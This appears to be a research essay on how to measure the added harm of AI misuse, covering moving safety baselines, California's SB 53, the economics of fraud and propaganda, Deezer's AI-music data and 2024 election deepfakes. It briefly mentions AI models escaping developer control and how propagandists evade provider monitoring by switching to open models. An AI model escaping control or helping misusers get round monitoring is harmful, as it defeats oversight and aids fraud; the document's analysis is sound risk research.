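- Low switching costs: they can move to it easily. This may fail if the alternative is an open model that they would have to install and run themselves.
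- No complementarities: they gain nothing by using both models together. One model may be better at writing and another at programming, so that a person with access to both can do more than with either alone.

The brief rates the first two conditions as questionable and the third as unlikely to hold. These ratings are based on reasoning rather than data about what criminals do. The right ratings probably depend on the harm, because a professional fraudster can try six models in an afternoon, while somebody acting on impulse may only ever open the chatbot already on their phone.

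Suppose 100 people want help with a fraud, and one company's model will give it. If all 100 know about that model and can use it, a second company adds no fraud by dropping its own safeguards. But if 30 of them have never heard of it and another 10 can't get it to run, only 60 get help. If the other 40 already use the second company's model, dropping its safeguards raises the number who get help from 60 to 100, an increase of two thirds.

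The argument is weaker still for harm that nobody intends. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous health advice, the number of victims depends on how many people use it, and a second such chatbot puts its own users at risk whether or not the first exists. The same applies to a model that might escape its developer's control. If two such models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99<sup>2</sup>, or almost 2%.

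A company also has to know how capable and how well protected its competitor's model is, which is difficult to judge from outside. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards while still unsure whether even its own model had passed the threshold that required them. Competitors keep some of their safeguards confidential, and a company that wants to cut costs has an incentive to assume those are weak.

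Even when a company gets all of this right, the comparison can hide harm that companies could prevent together. Imagine two companies with equally capable models. If either lacks safeguards, there are 100 frauds a year, and if both have them, there are only 40. When neither has safeguards, each company can correctly show that adding them alone would prevent nothing, yet together they could prevent 60 frauds a year. Williams and colleagues compare this to several mines exposing one worker to asbestos. The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* attacks the whole concept of marginal risk for justifying unacceptable risks.

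A moving baseline suits a company deciding on one safeguard, as long as the people the safeguard would stop have an easy alternative. A government deciding whether the whole industry is safe enough needs a different baseline, because it can require every company to act at once. The relevant comparison is then with a world in which all the companies have safeguards, or with one that has no language models.

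### A rule from European transport

Moving baselines also exist outside AI. European transport regulation has a principle called GAMAB, from the French *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("globally at least as good"). The principle, which Williams and colleagues cite in a footnote, requires that a new system be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

When engineers build a safer signalling system, later systems have to match it, so the baseline moves toward safety. Under the AI companies' clauses, the baseline can move away from safety, because a careless competitor gives others a reason to relax their safeguards. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. They do find similar reasoning in biosecurity, where one more laboratory working with a virus that many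 others already hold may add relatively little risk, but those laboratories work under strict regulatory oversight.

AI policy now includes something close to the transport rule. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could commit to safety standards at least as stringent as the industry's current ones, and share enough information for others to do the same. Anthropic's current policy promises to match or exceed its competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay its own models until it does. The promise applies only to models that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. It also holds only if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to have one, can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, so one competitor without such a case would be enough to release Anthropic from the promise.

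The rule that a new system be at least as good as existing ones would also need some adjustment, because a new railway signalling system usually replaces an old one, while a new chatbot often joins those already in use. Suppose an existing chatbot causes three serious incidents per million conversations and a new one causes two. The new one is safer per conversation, but if each has 100 million conversations and the older one loses no users, total incidents rise from 300 to 500. The rule protects people fully only if they switch from the worse model to the better one.

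### How the law builds in a baseline

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) includes a baseline in its definition of catastrophic risk. The Act requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce such risks. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May explaining how its practices align with this law and European rules.

The definition excludes risk from information a model outputs if it is "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from "a source other than a foundation model". Foundation models are general-purpose AI models trained on broad data, and they include large language models. If the pathogen information in Gopal and colleagues' study was on the public internet in much the same form, a developer would not have to count the model's repetition of it as a catastrophic risk.

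The last words of the exclusion set the baseline at what people could find without AI. A developer can point to a textbook or a website, but not to a competitor's chatbot. If ten companies released models that all explained the same unpublished technique, none could cite the other nine models to qualify for the exclusion, so the clause would not excuse the compounding of small increases that worries Chen and Alaga.

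However, the exclusion covers only information, not what a model does, such as carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision. It also doesn't say how to treat a model that collects facts from 30 scientific papers, puts them in order and corrects a beginner's mistakes. Each fact may be public, but the tutoring is not, and a court would have to decide whether the published facts and the tutoring are in a "substantially similar form". If somebody posts a chatbot's answer on a website, the answer becomes public, but it is unclear whether its source is the website or the model. If courts chose the website, AI-written text could slowly shift a baseline that was supposed to exclude it.

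Most of the harms in this dispute fall below the Act's threshold. A catastrophic risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Ordinary fraud spreads its losses over many victims and incidents, and propaganda seldom causes measurable casualties or damage.

European rules are less definite. Williams and colleagues say the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to let companies consider open models when deciding how well to protect their own from theft. This makes some sense, since a thief gains little by stealing a model if an equally capable one is free to download. They find it much less clear whether a company may also use competitors' models to justify weaker safeguards against harmful use.

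### Can anyone still observe a human baseline?

A pre-AI baseline gets harder to measure every year because propagandists and fraudsters now use AI. Researchers who collect fraudulent emails today can't assume that people wrote them. Sorting them by eye is unlikely to work, since volunteers could not pick out the GPT-2 comments in the Idaho consultation in 2019, and models write far better now.

If researchers mistake AI-assisted work for human work, they will underestimate the difference a model makes. Let *d* be the true difference between AI-written and human-written letters, and *s* the share of the supposedly human letters that a model in fact wrote. If those letters perform like the rest of the AI-written ones, then:

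measured difference = (1 − *s*) × *d*

Suppose 2% of people reply to a letter written by a human fraudster and 6% reply to one written by a model. If models wrote half the letters in the "human" sample, that sample will have a 4% reply rate, and the measured difference will be two percentage points instead of four. Once every fraudster uses a model, the measured difference will be zero. A company could then accurately report that its model writes no better than fraudsters do, because the fraudsters are using models too.

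Researchers can still create a human baseline in a controlled trial by blocking AI tools, as Hong and colleagues did. This gets harder as companies build AI into search engines and word processors. The participants are also working without a tool they are used to. Someone who has drafted everything with a chatbot for three years may write worse without it than a similar person did in 2021, and using them as the baseline would exaggerate how much the model adds to 2021 levels of skill.

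Another option is to reconstruct the baseline from records. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to do this for a particular scenario, such as a cyberattack. Analysts break the scenario into parameters and estimate what each would be without language models. They rely heavily on historical frequencies, past cases and incident reports, and have at least one specialist review every scenario. Then they estimate how language models change the figures. The method does not directly apply to scenarios in which an AI system escapes control, because there is no baseline rate for such events.

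Records from before late 2022, when ChatGPT made language models widely available, are mostly free of AI-written text. But an analyst who uses them as a baseline has to adjust for everything besides AI that has changed since, and each adjustment is an estimate that critics can dispute.

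## If people can already do it, why would a lower cost matter?

Records from before language models show what fraudsters and propagandists did at the prices of the time. They could have done a lot more, but much of it was not worth doing at those prices.

The amount of harm people do depends on how often they find it worth the effort, as well as on whether they are able to do it. Anyone reasonably fit can walk from London to Edinburgh, yet far more people make the journey now that there are trains. People who are sceptical about the harms of AI sometimes overlook this when they argue that a model adds nothing because some person could have written a text just as harmful. Their premise is often true, but it only concerns ability.

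Herley writes in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* that for attackers who are after money, the average gain from an attack, counting the attacks that fail, has to exceed the cost. That cost includes finding victims and turning stolen access into cash, so an attack can be technically easy and still lose money. Herley calls cost the "principal brake on attacker effort" and says that if attacks were really free, we would wonder why there was so little spam. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) describe a thief who gets into a bank account by knowing the name of the owner's dog. This works occasionally, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

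### When a fraud starts to pay

Suppose a fraudulent message tailored to its recipient takes $4 of labour to write. It succeeds 2% of the time and brings in $100 when it does, or $2 on average. The sender would lose an average of $2 per message, so nobody sends it. If a model can write equally convincing messages for $0.10 each, the average profit is $1.90 per message. A fraudster with a list of 100,000 people can now spend $10,000, defraud 2,000 of them and take $200,000. Before the model there were no victims, although a person could have written every one of those messages.

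The size of the saving matters less here than whether it brings the cost below the break-even point of $2. A fall from $4 to $2.10 would produce no victims, and a further fall to $1.90 would produce all 2,000. Falling from there to $0.10 would raise the fraudster's profit but add no victims, because everyone on the list already gets a message.

Real victims differ in how much they have to lose. If 2% of messages succeed, a message that costs $4 is profitable only when the victim would lose more than $200. At $0.10 per message, that threshold falls to $5. Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argues more generally that attackers who spend effort on each victim have to pick people of above-average value. Criminals could therefore have already been sending tailored messages even though most people were unprofitable to target.

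Picking the right people is also difficult, and Herley shows how the difficulty depends on cost. Suppose one person in 10,000 would fall for a fraud, and the fraudster breaks even if one attempt in 20 succeeds. The fraudster must then find a sign about 500 times more common among likely victims than among everyone else (1/20 divided by 1/10,000). Even doctors with decades of data rarely have a test that good. If the cost of an attempt falls forty-fold, as in the example above, the fraudster breaks even with one success in 800, and the sign needs to be only 12.5 times more common.

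Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argue that attackers have traditionally had to choose between studying one rich target closely and doing the same crude thing to millions of people. The team, which included researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested whether language models could do both, using half a million emails from the accounts of 150 employees of Enron, an American energy company. Conventional software for finding sensitive data cost $1.50 to run and found slightly more than 300 passwords, with almost a third of its hits wrong. Language models cost $60 to $100 to run on the same emails, and one found more than 600 passwords, with under 5% of its hits wrong. The extra expense was worthwhile if a password was worth more than $0.40.

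A model also found, without human help, that one executive was having an affair with another employee, which a criminal could use for blackmail. A person could have found this too, but reading half a million emails at 30 seconds each takes more than 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work. Few blackmailers would spend that long reading strangers' emails in the hope of finding something.

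### What a propagandist saves

How far a model lowers costs depends on how much human work is left over. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, put figures into the sort of calculation that Goldstein and colleagues had set out for propagandists. As there, *w* is the hourly wage and *p* the share of drafts that are usable. *L* is the number of posts a worker can write in an hour, α is how many times faster the worker can generate and review a draft than write a post, and *IC* (for inference cost) is the cost of the computing for one draft. The model saves money when:

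(*w* / (α*L*) + *IC*) / *p* < *w* / *L*

If computing is almost free, this again comes down to whether α is greater than 1/*p*.

Musser took wages and output mainly from job adverts and press reports about Russian operations. Pay ranged from $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and output from 5 to 25 posts an hour, for an average cost of about $0.44 a post. For α, how many times faster a person can review a draft than write a post, he had to rely on studies of programmers using AI, and he tried every value from 2 to 10. On average, a model paid for itself once about 25% of its drafts were usable. Over a campaign of ten million posts, a model with 75% usable drafts would save about $3 million, though his 95% range ran from $430,000 to $9.4 million.

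If *w* / *L* = $0.44, *IC* = $0.01, α = 5 and *p* = 0.5, each draft costs $0.088 in labour and $0.01 in computing. The worker needs two drafts on average, so a usable post costs about $0.20, a saving of 55%.

These are 2023 prices, and computing has since become much cheaper. Carlini and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini, a small model priced at a hundredth of the original GPT-4, identified secrets in emails more precisely. Yet if *IC* falls a hundredfold in the example, the cost of a post drops only from about $0.20 to $0.18, because almost all the rest is wages.

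The more important change is that models need less supervision. Musser thought most operators were unlikely to let the models of 2023 post without review. By November 2026, *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) described scammers' move from automated messages to AI systems that carry on whole conversations by themselves. If nobody reviews the drafts and all of them are good enough to post, the formula no longer includes a wage, and a post costs $0.01 even at the old computing price, a saving of 98%.

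Because cost matters, a safeguard can reduce misuse without making it impossible. Musser estimated that propagandists would go back to human writers if each output carried a 10% chance that the company providing the model would detect them and close their account. Opening a new account would take a worker between half an hour and two hours, and at that rate of detection the lost time would cancel out the savings from using the model. Detecting even one output in a thousand would add some cost.

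Monitoring by the company that runs a model raises a propagandist's costs much less if an open model is available. Without one, monitoring could cost the propagandist up to about $3.5 million over ten million posts. If an open model were 90% as reliable as the company's, and both produced usable drafts more than half the time, monitoring would cost under $250,000, because the propagandist would switch to the open model.

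### From cheaper posts to more posts

A saving of 55% may lead to many more posts or to none. Economists describe the response with a number called elasticity, which measures how strongly the quantity of something responds to its cost. If the elasticity is a constant ε, then:

posts after / posts before = (old cost / new cost)<sup>ε</sup>

In the example, the old cost is about 2.2 times the new one. At an elasticity of 0, the saving adds no posts, as would happen if a ministry wanted exactly 1,000 posts a day and kept the money it saved. At 1, the number of posts multiplies by about 2.2, as would happen if the ministry had a fixed budget for posts and spent all of it. At 2, it multiplies by about 5. Elasticity need not be constant. In the example of the $4 message, lowering the cost had no effect until it reached $2, and then the effect was enormous.

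Musser estimated how much propagandists could save by using language models, but didn't estimate how much more propaganda they would produce if it cost less. He also gave reasons to doubt that propagandists respond to costs as a business would. A government department whose status depends on how many staff it has may not want to replace them, and Russian propagandists made little use of deepfakes for years after they became available. Private firms that sell disinformation have a stronger incentive to cut costs, and states paid such firms at least $60 million between January 2019 and November 2020.

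Defenders of the original objection can reasonably reply that writing may be a small part of what an operation costs. If it is 10% of the total, a 55% saving on writing lowers the total cost by only 5.5%. At an elasticity of 1, output then rises by about 6%, far less than the 2.2-fold increase above. The table repeats the calculation for other shares.

| Share of total cost spent on writing | Extra output if writing costs 55% less | Extra output if writing is free |
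|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 11% |
| 50% | 38% | 100% |
| 90% | about 100% | 900% |

It isn't obvious which row is realistic. Musser, like Kapoor and colleagues, thinks fake accounts often cost more than the posts. But he cites a press report that the Internet Research Agency had a budget of about $10 million in 2014 and set aside half to pay out in cash, probably as wages for its 600 employees. Not all of them were writers, so if the report is right, writing must have taken less than half of the budget, though it may well have taken more than a tenth.

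The reply also works better for new operations than for existing ones. Suppose a group has spent $90,000 on accounts and spends $10,000 on posts. Writing is 10% of its total cost, but because it already has the accounts, the cost of one more post is almost entirely writing. The group saves nearly the full 55% on each extra post, until it reaches the number its accounts can publish without attracting attention.

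Fraud has its own bottleneck, which is the supply of bank accounts for moving stolen money. Fraudsters often use the accounts of "money mules", who pass the money on, sometimes without knowing where it came from. Satyam and colleagues simulated scammers who have 50 mule accounts and talk to both real victims and AI agents posing as victims. The agents try to get a scammer to reveal an account so that a bank can shut it down.

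When the scammers worked eight times faster, they ran out of accounts in about two hours instead of sixteen, after roughly the same number of conversations. When their conversations became eight times cheaper, they earned 37% more from each, but they stayed longer with the fake victims and gave away accounts sooner. They had 28% fewer conversations, so their total earnings hardly changed.

This is a simulation, and its scammers stop when the 50 accounts run out. Real scammers could spend some of what they save on recruiting more mules. The simulated scammers also benefited from reaching more people. With the same number of fake victims spread over eight times as many contacts, they had nearly four times as many conversations and earned almost twice as much from each. A bottleneck that still limits scammers when conversations get cheaper may therefore stop limiting them if they spend the savings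 on contacting more people and the defenders don't keep up.

### More attempts, better attempts and different victims

So far the model has changed only the cost of an attempt. It may also change how often attempts succeed and how much each one takes. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the expected harm from one kind of attack as a product:

harm = number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success

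Because the three factors multiply, a model that raised each by just 26% would double the harm (1.26<sup>3</sup> ≈ 2).

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of uplift in a similar way. Efficacy uplift is the probability that an attack succeeds with AI divided by the probability without it. Volume uplift is the number of attacks with AI divided by the number without it, where the number of attacks is the number of attackers multiplied by attempts per attacker. Target uplift is the ability to go after larger, richer or better defended victims, and the team found no simple equation for it. In the $4 example, the success rate stays at 2%, so the efficacy uplift is 1 and all the added harm comes from volume. A test that measured only whether the model's message was more persuasive would miss that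 harm.

The team estimated these effects for nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. In seven of the nine, the AI of late 2025 increased the expected harm. In some scenarios AI mainly brought in more attackers, and in others it mainly raised the chance of success or the damage. AI did not consistently favour beginners or experts.

The evidence on target uplift was mixed. AI increased the number of ransomware attackers who went after small companies but did little to increase the number who went after large ones. For critical infrastructure, the number of attackers grew more for large targets than for small ones, but the number of successful attacks grew more for small targets. The definition of target uplift also leaves out attackers moving to victims who were previously too poor to be worth the trouble, which is the change that worries Carlini and colleagues.

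These results are estimates, not counts of attacks. Murray and colleagues had nine human specialists estimate the effects for one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms. For the other scenarios, they used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play several experts. Where they could compare both kinds of estimate, the humans expected a much larger increase in harm than the model did. They did not model how defenders would adapt, and they advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

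The 2025 estimates also predate a jump in models' ability. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company's network in six of ten attempts. No model had completed all 32 before 2026. Efficacy may therefore matter more now than it did in those estimates.

The number of attempts per attacker was not the largest source of change in any of the nine scenarios. The simulated experts explained that attackers lacked the infrastructure to make more attempts and would run a greater risk of detection if they did. These bottlenecks limit each attacker, but newcomers can bring their own accounts and contacts.

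Suppose 100 professional fraudsters each defraud 50 people a year, and a shortage of money mules keeps them from exceeding 55 each even with a model's help. Their victims increase from 5,000 to 5,500. Suppose the model also makes fraud easy enough for 400 people who had never committed it to start, and each defrauds ten people, or 4,000 in all. If half of those 4,000 would have fallen for a professional anyway, the total is 7,500, a rise of 50%, and the beginners account for four fifths of the increase.

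Newcomers matter most where a lack of skill, language ability or patience used to keep people out. Anterola and colleagues also suggest that the volume of attacks may come to depend more on what AI can do by itself than on how many people are involved.

### What cheaper attacks cost defenders

A lower cost also makes it harder for defenders to discourage an attack. A condition from *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) shows why. If *b* is the reward from an attack that gets through, *d* the probability that the defender blocks it and *c* its cost, the attack pays only when:

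*b* × (1 − *d*) > *c*

In the earlier example, a message that reaches its target earns $2 on average. If each message costs $4, the fraud loses money even with no filter. At $1, a filter that stops more than half of the messages makes the fraud unprofitable. At $0.10 the filter has to stop more than 95%, and at $0.01 more than 99.5%. Each time the cost falls tenfold, defenders must cut the share of messages that get through to a tenth of what it was, and a filter that strict will probably block more honest mail too.

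Defenders' tools get cheaper too. A bank can use a language model to read suspicious messages as cheaply as a fraudster can use one to write them. But somebody still has to act on what the model finds. *Make the Adversary Spend More* (2026), a paper on cyber defence, warns that "discovery may become abundant, while absorption remains scarce". A security team that receives ten times as many accurate warnings but has no more staff may not be much safer.

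It is hard to predict which side gains more. In the simulation by Satyam and colleagues, scams stopped being profitable once fake victims made up about 58% of everyone the scammers contacted. Reaching that share would be hopeless with human volunteers but is at least conceivable with AI agents. When the agents got better at acting and the scammers got better at spotting them at the same time, the agents extracted account details in 37% of their conversations, up from 23%. But the scammers' average earnings did not fall, partly because better acting made conversations last longer.

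*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) reaches a gloomier result using a mathematical game between an attacker and a defender. As the attacker invests in AI, each dollar the defender spends on AI buys less protection, and the more the defender has spent, the more the attacker gains by eroding that protection. Both results depend on assumptions about how the two sides' tools interact, and neither comes from observing real attackers.

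Defence also costs money. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year (with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion), including security spending as well as victims' losses. If attacks became ten times more common and companies paid to stop all the extra ones, the total cost would rise even though there were no more victims than before.

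### AI music on Deezer

Music is the best documented test of what happens when production becomes almost free. Since early 2025, the French streaming service Deezer has used software to detect tracks made entirely by AI. Streaming services pay royalties per play, so a fraudster can upload music and have bots play it. If a track will earn only a few dollars this way, a fraudster may still think it worth a minute to generate with AI, though not a day to record in a studio.

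In October, Wendel (2026) reported for Deezer in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that the company was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks drew only 1–3% of streams, and up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. Lower production costs had therefore changed what people uploaded far more than what they heard.

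Earlier figures help show whether AI tracks replaced other music or added to it. VICE's *How Deezer is fighting fraudulent streams* gives the figures for June 2025 and April 2026, Deezer (2025) those for November 2025, and Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud* those for January 2026. Dividing the number of AI tracks by their share of uploads gives total uploads, and subtracting the AI tracks gives the number of other tracks.

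| Month | AI tracks a day | Share of uploads | Other tracks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | about 91,000 |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | about 97,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | about 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | about 95,000 |

AI uploads nearly quadrupled in ten months while other uploads stayed roughly level. AI music seems to have added to other uploads rather than displaced them, although they might have grown without it. The calculation is also rough. Michigan Public (2025) reported in August 2025 that nearly 30,000 AI tracks made up about 20% of uploads, which would put the other tracks at 120,000.

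The low share of streams is harder to interpret because Deezer was taking countermeasures throughout. It leaves AI tracks out of its recommendations and pays no royalties on streams it identifies as fraudulent. Without these measures the share might be higher. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, found that nearly 57% of more than 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from other services in October 2026 had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. One track in a playlist isn't much listening, but it suggests that some people will listen to AI music when it reaches them. Most of them may not have known the music was AI-generated, since 97% of people in a 2025 survey failed to tell AI songs from a real one.

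Keeping streams of AI tracks low takes work. Between January 2025 and August 2026, Deezer removed more than 42 million AI tracks from its recommendations, according to Wendel. It also plans to delete tracks that are linked to fraud or that nobody has played for months, as Belfiore (2026) reported in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour*. Nearly all the published figures come from Deezer, which has a commercial interest in the problem looking serious because it has sold its detection technology to other companies since January 2026 (Deezer, 2026).

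Even so, Deezer's numbers imply that most streaming fraud there doesn't involve AI music. Music In Africa reports that 8% of all streams on Deezer were fraudulent. If AI tracks draw between 1% and 3% of streams and 85% of those are fraudulent, they account for between about a tenth and a third of the fraud, and the rest comes from bots playing other music. We can't tell from upload counts whether the AI portion is new fraud or whether the fraudsters would otherwise have had their bots play something else.

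## Has AI made propaganda worse than people already made it?

Deezer can count how many AI tracks people upload and how often listeners play them. Researchers who study propaganda can often count what its makers publish, but they seldom know how many people read it.

A campaign's effect on opinion depends on three things:

total effect = number of items × average readers per item × average effect per reading

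AI makes it cheaper to produce more pieces of propaganda. If people read the extra pieces as well as the existing ones, the total effect grows. But if people have limited time for politics, each piece may get fewer readers and the total effect may stay the same. AI can also increase the effect of each reading by writing something more persuasive than a person would have.

### Is there a shortage of propaganda?

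When ChatGPT was new, many commentators predicted that AI would flood the internet with falsehoods. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, called these fears overblown. They addressed the fears that AI would increase the quantity of misinformation, improve its quality, and tailor it to each reader.

On quantity, they argued that more misinformation matters only if it is scarce or if people want more of it than they can find. Neither seemed true. The average internet user reads very few false stories, even though they are free and good journalism is often behind a paywall. A small and very active group reads most of them. These people have the same access to misinformation as everyone else, but they look for it, often because they are strong partisans or distrust institutions. Conspiracy theories are about as easy to find online in every country, but they are more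 popular in more corrupt ones. Additional misinformation would also compete for the same limited attention.

Simon, Altay and Mercier pointed out that Photoshop had long let people make convincing fakes, and that many propagandists didn't bother. A polished image can look less authentic than a crude one. AI can also help honest journalists, who start with a far larger audience. Simon, Altay and Mercier cite a calculation that the appeal of misinformation would have to grow 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news to offset the gains to reliable news. For example, if people read 50 reliable articles for every false one, making reliable articles 1% more appealing leads them to read an extra half an article. False stories would have to become 50% more appealing to gain as much.

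This calculation measures the balance between the true and false articles people read, not the added harm. If people read two false articles instead of one, and 60 reliable ones instead of 50, the balance would hardly change, but they would have read twice as many false articles.

The three argued that AI makes a message tailored to its reader cheaper to write but no cheaper to deliver. Targeted political advertising had shown small effects at best, and the models of 2023 had little information about the people they were writing for. They set aside as speculative the possibility that chatbots might befriend large numbers of people and then mislead them.

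They also acknowledged that most of their evidence came from wealthy democracies with competitive media, and that they could not rule out greater harm elsewhere. They studied misinformation, which only partly overlaps with propaganda. A propagandist can mislead people with a slanted selection of true stories, and counting falsehoods would not detect this.

Two of the three, Simon and Altay, returned to the subject after the many elections of 2024. Their paper *Don’t Panic (Yet)* (2025) reached much the same conclusion and described attention as "the main bottleneck". It relied partly on research into advertising. In one American experiment, about 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political adverts each over eight months, with minimal impact. This is strong evidence against the idea that repetition alone persuades voters, but weaker evidence about obscure subjects on which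 people have no settled opinion.

In the update, Simon and Altay now expected cheap, high-quality content to benefit producers of misinformation more than news organisations, because newspapers have a reputation to lose and already have more money. They also conceded that AI content might have a stronger impact where few other messages compete with it.

### Deepfakes and cheap fakes in 2024

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan tested the sceptical view on actual cases in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They examined every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections and found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78. One candidate in California, for example, had lost his voice to laryngitis and openly used a clone of it to talk to voters.

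For each of the 39 deceptive cases, the estimated cost of making something similar without AI, by hiring a photo editor, a video editor or a voice actor, was no more than a few hundred dollars. In the best-known case, voters in New Hampshire got a recorded phone call in which a copy of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. An impersonator could have recorded the message about as easily.

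Propagandists could also spend even less by making "cheap fakes", which are misleading items made with simple editing or by putting a genuine picture in a false context. In India, somebody cut the word "not" from a video of the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi saying that his opponent would not win. Counts from several countries suggest that such methods were far more common than AI in 2024. The American and first Indian figures below come from Kapoor and Narayanan, and the rest from Simon and Altay.

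| Country | What the count covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Known election misinformation | Cheap fakes about seven times as common as AI content |
| India | Items one fact-checker reviewed | Cheap fakes and ordinary edits about ten times as common as deepfakes |
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | About 1% contained AI content |
| Bangladesh | Items fact-checkers examined | 1.9% were deepfakes |
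| South Africa | Misleading election content | Very little AI content, mostly crude video |

The last four rows partly fill the gap that Simon, Altay and Mercier admitted in 2023. The WhatsApp figure is especially useful because it covers messages that people actually passed on. If AI content made up 1% of them, AI cannot have increased their number by much more than 1%, even if every AI-made message was additional. But researchers can only count the AI content they recognise. A false caption written with a chatbot looks like any other caption, so the picture above it would still count as a cheap fake.

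All of these countries hold competitive elections, so the figures are weak evidence about places where the government controls most of the news. They also cover only the tools of 2024. Simon and Altay expected some propagandists to switch from simpler fakes made without AI to deepfakes once a convincing one took minutes to make. If that has happened, the share of AI content will have risen a great deal, but much of the rise would be AI fakes replacing ones that people would otherwise have made without it.

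Kapoor and Narayanan's cost estimates have a weakness as a test of whether AI adds harm. They rely on a database of known cases, and successful deceptions are among the least likely to be noticed. Kapoor and Narayanan were surprised to find only 78 cases worldwide and acknowledged that many might be missing. Another list, which began a few months earlier, had 133.

The second weakness is that a low price for one fake does not show that people would have made the same number without AI. At $300 each, all 39 deceptive items would have cost $11,700, which almost any campaign could afford. But 10,000 different images would have cost $3 million. Whether a group would have paid that depends on how strongly propagandists respond to cost, the elasticity that Musser's cost model left out. The study is good evidence that AI added little to the famous fakes of 2024, because their makers had an affordable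 alternative, but it provides little evidence about mass production.

The two also say their argument about demand works best in close, polarised races where both main parties can already reach their voters. In a country where one side has far more money and staff, AI might help the weaker side catch up, or help the stronger side reach voters who speak a minority language.

### A Russian-linked site switches to AI

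The best evidence on mass production comes from one website, DC Weekly, which posed as an American news outlet and used fictitious journalists. It belonged to a network that spread stories favourable to the Kremlin. For *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) collected nearly everything the site published before the BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed it in December 2023. They analysed 22,889 articles from April to November of that year.

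The site adopted AI on about 20 September. Until then its operators had copied articles from partisan outlets, mainly The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, and replaced the original outlet's name with their own. They then used GPT-3 to rewrite stories from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers could date the change because the operators carelessly published some of the model's notes. One was a remark that the article took a cynical tone towards the US government and NATO. Others contained importance scores for each source article, so the operators were apparently using AI to choose stories as well as to write them.

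After the site switched to AI, it published 2.4 times as many articles a day, on a wider range of topics. To check whether quality had suffered, Wack and colleagues showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten published after it. The AI-written articles were slightly less persuasive, but the difference could easily have been chance. Readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

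This is a demanding comparison for AI, because copying and pasting already took almost no effort. The comparison suggests that the operators gained more than speed. With a model, they could rewrite an ordinary news story with the slant they wanted and avoid leaving a word-for-word copy that anyone could trace.

However, Wack and colleagues could not rule out that something else changed inside the operation when it adopted AI. Output had dropped sharply in the two months before the switch. They allowed for this by using the busier months before the slowdown as the baseline, but a slowdown followed by a surge might also mean that the operators had reorganised, hired people or received more money. The site also changed its sources on the same date, which gave it more stories to copy, and Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October then led to far more foreign news. A comparison with similar sites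 that did not adopt AI would have helped separate these causes, but the study had only one site.

Publishing more articles also does not necessarily mean having more influence. The site's purpose was to pass off invented stories as real news. One story claimed that President Zelensky of Ukraine had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media, including members of Congress. The AI-written news was mostly there to make the site look genuine. The study did not measure how many people read that news, or whether publishing 2.4 times as much of it helped the yacht story spread.

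Using AI to write filler news may help propagandists most after somebody exposes their site. Within months of the BBC's report, several near-identical sites had appeared under the names of other American cities. If operators can fill a new site with plausible news in a few days, they lose much less when they have to abandon the old one.

### From matching people to beating them

Researchers can more easily study how much reading an article changes someone's opinion, since they can show people the article and question them afterwards. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) did this with 8,221 Americans in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* They took six articles from covert campaigns that probably originated in Iran or Russia, and had GPT-3 write three articles on the topic of each. Then they asked people whether they agreed with each article's main claim, for instance that Saudi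 Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the Mexican border.

| What people had read on the topic | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3's articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, minus two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles from better-written instructions | 46.4% |
| The best of three such articles on each topic | 52.7% |

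The comparison between 47.4% and 43.5% is safer to rely on than the bottom row, which seems to show a person and a model together beating the original propagandists. The researchers used the survey results to pick the best articles, so some of those articles will have come top partly by luck. A propagandist would have to guess which article was best, or pay for a survey.

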